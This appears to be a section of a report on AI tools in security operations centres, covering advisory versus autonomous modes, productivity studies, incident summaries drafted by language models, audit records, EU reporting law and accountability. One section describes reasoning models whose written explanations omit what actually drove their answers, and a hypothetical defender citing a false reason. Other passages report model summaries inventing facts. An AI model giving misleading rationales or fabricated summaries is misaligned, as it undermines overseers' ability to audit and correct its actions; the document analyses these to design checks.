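In the SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, letting the defender isolate laptops after password-stealer alarms had a net benefit of about £39,600 a day, so each extra month in advisory mode would cost about £1.2 million. These amounts are invented and based on a £5,000 cost of waiting for approval during a real attack. If an analyst always answered within a minute, that cost would be much lower and the SOC could reasonably stay in advisory mode permanently.

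Most practitioners seem to want tools that only advise them. Nath and colleagues found only five posts about letting a language model handle whole classes of routine work unsupervised, although one described a system that isolates computers and disables accounts. One practitioner recommended treating the tool like an intern, who may gather information and flag problems but must not touch anything critical.

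Limiting an untested tool to giving advice is reasonable. But a general "advice only" rule treats isolating a laptop the same as shutting down a payment server. It also has no end date, so a tool that has performed well for a year gets no more authority than a new one.

### Measured gains in live operations

Whether unused automation is a loss depends on how much it would have helped, and much of the evidence comes from Microsoft, which sells the tools it tested. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) studied Security Copilot, an assistant that summarises incidents, suggests responses and writes log searches. They compared how the time to resolve an incident changed in 89 organisations that had started using it and 88 similar ones that hadn't, covering 95,522 incidents over 180 days in 2024.

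In the first month, the organisations with Copilot were about 3% slower than expected from the comparison. They were 13% faster in the second month and 30% faster from the third month. Chance could easily explain the first two results. The third was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and the published standard error implies that the true reduction could plausibly be from less than 1% to about 51%.

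The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove Copilot caused the improvement. For example, an organisation whose security budget has just grown might buy Copilot and hire more analysts at the same time. The researchers still write that adopters clearly saw a productivity gain, which is too strong a claim for these data.

Other features of the study limit what it shows about disuse. It included only organisations that had run Copilot at least 200 times, so it left out those that tried it briefly and gave up. It also counted only incidents resolved within 12 hours. Resolution time runs from when an analyst opens an incident until she marks it resolved, which isn't the same as the work she puts in. A quick resolution may also be wrong.

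If the gain does take three months to appear, a SOC that judges a tool after four weeks may reject it too early. The researchers suggest that organisations need time to fit Copilot into their work. This is plausible, but the monthly estimates are too uncertain to confirm it.

Microsoft has also published randomised trials, which avoid the bias that comes from comparing those who chose to adopt a tool with those who didn't. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), people with Copilot were 34.5% more accurate and 29.8% faster on average. But they were administrators doing set tasks with accounts and devices, not analysts investigating attacks. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) describes a system that recommends responses to analysts around the world. It reports positive feedback on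 89% of user interactions, but people can like a recommendation that is wrong or saves no time.

The phishing trial by Bono shows that the largest gains may come from giving analysts fewer emails to review. Analysts with the agent found malicious emails 6.5 times as fast as those without it, and 83% of that gain came from skipping emails that the agent considered harmless. When analysts reviewed the whole queue, those with the agent took about 11% less time, a difference that could be due to chance.

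The university researchers, working outside Microsoft, roughly estimated savings of 30–50% for the Companion's main users, which is similar to the Copilot result. Savings of around 30% are believable for a tool that suits the job, but none of these studies shows that a typical SOC would get them.

### Can a SOC keep up without AI?

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, asks whether SOCs that refuse AI can survive. He starts by calculating that a SOC that receives 4,500 alerts a day and spends ten minutes on each needs 750 hours of work a day, or nearly 94 analysts on eight-hour shifts without breaks. According to the SANS Institute, which published the paper, the vendor TandemTrace sponsored it, and the paper uses TandemTrace's product as its example.

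The calculation is right, but it doesn't show that an AI assistant solves the problem. If an assistant cut the time per alert from ten minutes to six, the same 40% saving as in the earlier table, the SOC would still need 56 analysts. A team of ten could handle 800 alerts a day, so software would have to handle the other 3,700 without human review.

Part of that work needs no AI. An engineer can correct a badly written rule, which may produce hundreds of identical false alarms a day. Ordinary software can group duplicates and close alerts about approved activity. If such changes halved the number of alerts, ten analysts working entirely by hand could cover 21% of the queue instead of 11%, but most of it would still go unreviewed.

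If a language model closes the rest, the SOC depends on it not to dismiss attacks. Tsegai and colleagues tested five kinds of agent, and each dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts. Those agents used GPT-4.1. Newer models may do much better, but a SOC would have to test them on its own alerts.

However, if a SOC rejects an unreliable agent, some alerts may not be investigated at all. Fuchs cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts, and reports that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Suppose a SOC ignores 2,000 alerts a day, two of which come from real attacks. An agent that missed 40% of attacks would still find an average of 1.2 a day that would otherwise go unseen. If it also flagged 2% of the harmless alerts, analysts would have about 40 false alarms to check each day. At ten minutes each, these would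 take about 6.7 hours, which is most of one analyst's shift.

The same agent could therefore be worth using on alerts that nobody reads but dangerous as a replacement for careful investigation. Its usefulness on unread alerts is a better argument for adoption than the claim that SOCs without AI can't survive. The argument holds only if the SOC would otherwise have ignored those alerts and analysts don't start trusting the agent's dismissals of other alerts.

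Some of the paper's other evidence is weaker. It cites research finding that teams of people and AI did about 25% better than either alone. However, the meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier found that such teams did worse on average than the better of the two. The paper also reports that organisations with AI security tools contain breaches about 108 days faster, but those organisations may simply have more money and staff. It acknowledges that fully human SOCs may still suit very small or highly regulated organisations.

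### What reduces disuse

The evidence is strongest for making output quicker to check. Analysts at the university used the Companion far more once it attached screenshots of its evidence. The formula also supports this, since each minute cut from the checking time, v, saves a minute on every alert.

That study and the company fieldwork both support involving analysts in the design, but the two research teams overlapped and neither study had a comparison group. A SOC can start with the easiest part, collecting examples of good searches and reports from its own analysts. It has to set aside time for this, because the company fieldwork suggests that they won't find the time themselves. If 12 analysts each spend half an hour a week on it, that is six hours of work a week.

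The company's second tool is some evidence that organisations should settle access to data before anyone builds a tool. A governance team could approve a standard set of read-only connections in advance, so that each new tool doesn't need its own negotiation. When the team refuses a request, it should explain what would lead it to approve the request.

If each action and type of alert had its own switch, a SOC could turn off the automation that causes trouble and keep the rest. The arithmetic for scripts and password stealers supports this, as does the experience of FireEye's customers, who apparently gave up automatic deletion altogether because it sometimes blocked legitimate traffic. No trial cited here has tested whether separate switches lead SOCs to leave more automation on.

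The case for shifting blame away from the engineer also rests on reasoning about incentives. A manager with authority over the affected computers could approve the setting and accept in advance that some isolations will be wrong. Managers will otherwise hear about every wrongful isolation but none of the delays, so the SOC should also show them the harm caused by waiting, for example with a monthly report of how long real attacks continued while the defender waited for approval.

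A tool in advisory mode needs a review date, on which the SOC either grants it permission to act or records what evidence is still missing. A rejected tool also needs a review date, because a new version may deserve another test.

A SOC can test whether its analysts are right to avoid an assistant by timing a small sample of alerts. It could take 40 alerts of one type and assign half at random to the assistant, so that analysts can't pick the easy ones. With the times in the first example, the test would take just under 11 hours, nearly all of it work the analysts would have to do anyway. Twenty alerts per group would reveal a large difference in time, but are far too few to show whether the assistant misses attacks.

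Incident reviews should also cover unused automation. They could list each automatic response that was off, who decided to leave it off and why, and whether it would probably have helped. A review like this after the Target breach would have recorded that the team had switched off automatic deletion and that nobody had acted on the alerts.

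## How analysts explain the defender's actions to others

When an autonomous defender acts, the people affected usually ask an analyst why. Suppose that at 02:10 someone logs in to the finance director's account from a country where the company has no office, and a new rule starts forwarding his email to an outside address. At 02:13 the agent suspends the account, as its permissions allow. At 07:30 the director can't log in, and he has to approve a £2 million payment to a supplier by 10:00.

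The analyst doesn't yet know whether an intruder stole the password or the director was working late in a hotel. She still has to answer several people:

| Who asks | What they want to know | What the analyst should give them |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | When can I work again? | A phone call, the time of the next update and another way to approve the payment |
| Owner of the payment system | Did anyone use the account to move money? | Everything the account did after the login, and any gaps in the logs |
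| Managers | Was the agent allowed to do this, and what did it cost? | The rule that permitted it, who approved that rule and the effects so far |
| Customers | Does this affect me? | Confirmed effects on their data or service, and what they should do |
| Regulator | How serious is it, and when did you know? | Times, severity, the suspected cause and the measures taken |
| Investigator | Can I check this myself? | The original records, unedited |

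The analyst should phone the director because an intruder may be reading his email. If she suspects the director himself, she should not tell him what triggered the suspension until an investigator has secured the records. Otherwise, she should give everyone the same facts and say what is still unknown, because a manager who announces too early that the company stopped an attack may have to retract the claim.

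### Summaries by a model, an analyst or both

A language model can draft such explanations, and the best evidence of how well it does so comes from Google. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each of phishing, malware, exposed credentials, intrusions into cloud systems and coin mining (in which criminals use someone else's computers to make cryptocurrency). Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read the investigation notes and summarised each incident in two or three sentences that a lawyer or junior colleague could follow.

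In the first experiment, 15 analysts compared pairs of summaries labelled only A and B, one written by the model and the other by an analyst at the time. In the second, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts. Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier work then compared each edited draft with the original human summary.

| Summary compared with the analyst's original | Preferred the new summary | About the same | Preferred the original |
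|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (211 comparisons) | 39% | Not an option | 61% |
| Model's draft edited by an analyst (150 comparisons) | 77% | 11% | 11% |

Analysts pointed out factual errors in 42% of the comparisons involving the model's unedited summaries and missing details in 35%. They questioned the facts in the human summaries in only 4%. The human summaries had gaps too, since analysts credited the model with useful extra detail in 41% of the comparisons. The model did worst on malware, where analysts preferred the human summary 79% of the time. It did about as well as people on phishing and coin mining.

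The 77% doesn't show that working with the model improved the analysts' writing, because the original writers were closing real incidents, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors were taking part in an experiment. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the 67 summaries that analysts wrote from scratch in the same experiment, but Kramer and colleagues don't report that comparison. The edited summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264 for the originals, and the two judges may simply have liked the extra detail.

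Analysts took 250 seconds on average to edit a draft and 310 to write from scratch, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups first had to read up on an unfamiliar incident, which may have taken most of the time. Analysts found editing easier than starting afresh for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%, and they reported correcting at least one factual error in 59%. The paper doesn't report how many errors remained after editing, which would matter more to a regulator than readability. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now an old model, and current ones may make fewer mistakes.

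Some of the errors matter a great deal outside the SOC. One summary included a claim, found nowhere in the notes, that a project's owner was working to improve security. Another included a guess about how a key had leaked. A third gave the wrong reason for closing a case, that no action was needed, although the analyst had closed it for lack of data. If a model wrote that the finance director's intruder "used a stolen password, which the company has reset", the stolen password and the reset could both be invented, even though they would sound routine.

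Of the 13 analysts who answered a survey afterwards, seven preferred to start from a draft and five preferred to write alone. One analyst valued writing summaries because "it forces me to zoom out of the details of a case", which helped in checking that the investigation had followed every lead. A SOC could keep some of this benefit by having the model draft the timeline and the analyst write the cause and conclusion, though the study didn't test this.

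### What a decision record needs

A summary is enough for readers who trust its writer, but an investigator who wants to check the suspension needs the record behind it. For auditability, Lohn and colleagues require the system to log and archive an agent's decisions and rationale, so that people can later check whether its actions were lawful and proportionate, even if it worked too fast for anyone to follow.

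For the finance director's account, a usable record would contain:

- the alert and every search, with the results exactly as the agent received them (a link to the login records is no use if the company deletes them after 90 days);
- the versions of the model, its standing instructions and its tools;
- the permission the agent used, who approved it and when it expires;
- every command, with its time and the account system's response;
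- when the software notified an analyst, when she opened the notice, what it showed her and what she could do about it;
- who later restored the account, and on what evidence.

All the times should use one time zone. If the login server uses British Summer Time and the agent's log uses Coordinated Universal Time, the login appears at 02:10 and the suspension at 01:13, so the suspension seems to come almost an hour before the login that prompted it.

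The record should also keep the model's original output, because the same model can give a different answer when someone runs the case again.

### When the written reason is not the real one

The rationale is the least dependable part of the record, because a language model's explanation can misdescribe its own behaviour.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason. Yet in those cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and quiz questions aren't security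 alerts, so the rates in a security operations center could be quite different. But a defensive agent could easily leave out its reasons in the same way. It might suspend a director's account because of a line in one of the director's emails, then mention only a foreign login in its explanation.

Rerunning the case with changed evidence, as in the earlier example of the file fingerprint, can expose such a gap. Suppose the agent wrote that it suspended the account because of the forwarding rule. In 20 reruns of the saved case, it suspends the account 19 times. It still does so 18 times with the forwarding rule removed, but only four times with the foreign login removed. The login evidently mattered more than the forwarding rule. The test shows how the model tends to behave, but it can't prove what caused a particular decision. It also requires the same version of the model, which the provider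 may have withdrawn.

The company can avoid relying on the model's explanation for an action by writing the conditions for that action into the agent's permissions. For example, if the agent may suspend an account only after a foreign login and a new forwarding rule within ten minutes, ordinary software can check for both events before allowing the suspension. The analyst can then justify the suspension to the director by explaining that the events met conditions the company had approved, whether or not the model's explanation is accurate.

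### What EU law requires

Some of these explanations are legal duties. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive applies to organisations that it classes as essential or important, in sectors such as energy, transport and health, and member states put it into effect through national law. The text on EUR-Lex sets these deadlines for a significant incident:

| Report | Deadline | In the example, counting from 02:13 on Thursday |
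|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | 02:13 on Friday |
| Incident notification, with a first assessment of severity and impact | 72 hours after becoming aware | 02:13 on Sunday |
| Final report, with the likely cause and the measures taken | One month after the notification | About a month later |

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report then and the final report within a month of handling the incident. Article 23 leaves open whether an organisation "becomes aware" when its software raises an alarm or when a person understands what has happened, so the cautious choice is to count from the alarm.

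An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to other people. An attack may therefore have to be reported even if the agent stopped it. An intruder in an account that can approve £2 million payments might have been able to cause severe loss even if the agent locked him out after three minutes. If the supposed intruder was the director in his hotel, there is probably nothing to report. A defender that wrongly shut down a payment server might well cause a reportable incident with no attacker involved, because the test depends on the harm. The words "where applicable" also qualify the requirement to say in the early warning whether anyone suspects a malicious act.

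Reporting an incident does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. But the directive treats failing to report one, or giving false or grossly inaccurate information about it, as a serious infringement. This is a good reason not to send a regulator an unchecked summary from a model that invents security improvements. National law must set a maximum fine of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for an essential organisation, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for an important one, whichever is higher in each case.

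One incident may trigger several sets of rules. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six that a current EU proposal would affect, including the GDPR on personal data. The proposal would create a single reporting portal, but Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2's triggers and deadlines would stay the same. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, negotiations were expected to run well into 2027.

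The EU's AI Act adds fewer requirements than one might expect. Its strictest general rules, including duties on logging and human oversight, cover "high-risk" systems such as safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed safety components to systems whose provider intends them to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also postponed the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the published text.

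A defender used only for security appears to fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The Act's explanatory text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines contain the same exclusion. A defender that also controlled fire alarms in a cloud computing centre couldn't rely on it, because the Commission gives control of those alarms as an example of a high-risk use. A recital guides how courts read a law but isn't binding, and the guidelines were still a draft.

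The amended AI Act requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who operate it, even when the system is not high-risk. Recording the model's version and the exact search results is good practice, and so is phoning the director. But without that record, a company covered by NIS2 would struggle to write an accurate final report. Regulators can also demand evidence that the company's security policies work in practice.

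### Who is responsible when the agent is wrong

Lohn and colleagues expected agents to miss attacks, overreact to imagined ones and fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a human. They warned that it might then be unclear who was at fault or how to assess the damage. They noted that similar questions already arise with security vendors and human defenders, and saw no immediate need for new regulation.

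Under NIS2, the organisation has the duty to report, even if a contractor writes the report. Its management body must approve and oversee the security measures, and national law must make it possible to hold managers liable for infringements. The articles on governance and reporting place no comparable duty on an individual analyst. Depending on contracts and national law, her employer may still discipline her, and an organisation may be able to recover losses from a vendor.

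Within the company, responsibility should follow the decision that led to the harm. If managers approved a rule knowing that it would cause some mistaken suspensions, they are responsible when the agent wrongly suspends the finance director's account under that rule. If an engineer gave the agent wider permissions than the managers had approved, the engineer bears more of the responsibility. If the agent closed an alert about a real intruder without showing it to anyone, the analyst on shift is not at fault for missing it. Those who decided that nobody would review such alerts should answer for it, and perhaps the vendor should too if the product fell short of what the vendor had promised.

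### When it is fair to hold the analyst accountable

Companies often say that the analyst remains accountable whatever the software does. This gives a named person a reason to check the agent's work, and it gives the director someone to ask for an explanation. But holding the analyst accountable is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to change the outcome.

Suppose the agent sent the analyst 40 notices of automatic actions between two and three o'clock, and each took eight minutes to check. Checking them all would have taken 320 minutes, and she had 60, so she could have checked only seven. If the suspension of the director's account wasn't among those seven, the fault lies with whoever assigned one person to work that needed more than five people. Or she might have opened the notice and found only "suspicious login, high confidence", with no access to the travel bookings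 that would have explained the login. Or she might have known about the hotel but needed the head of IT, who was asleep, to restore the account.

By eight o'clock, the director may have phoned from his hotel and explained the forwarding rule, the analyst may have confirmed his identity and seen his booking, and the head of IT may have authorised her to restore the account. If she then leaves it suspended until noon without a good reason and the payment misses its deadline, she is responsible for that delay, but not for the hours before it. Similarly, if she signed a draft summary containing an invented password reset, it is reasonable to hold her responsible if she had ten minutes and the full record to check it. If her manager gave her 30 seconds, the manager shares the blame.
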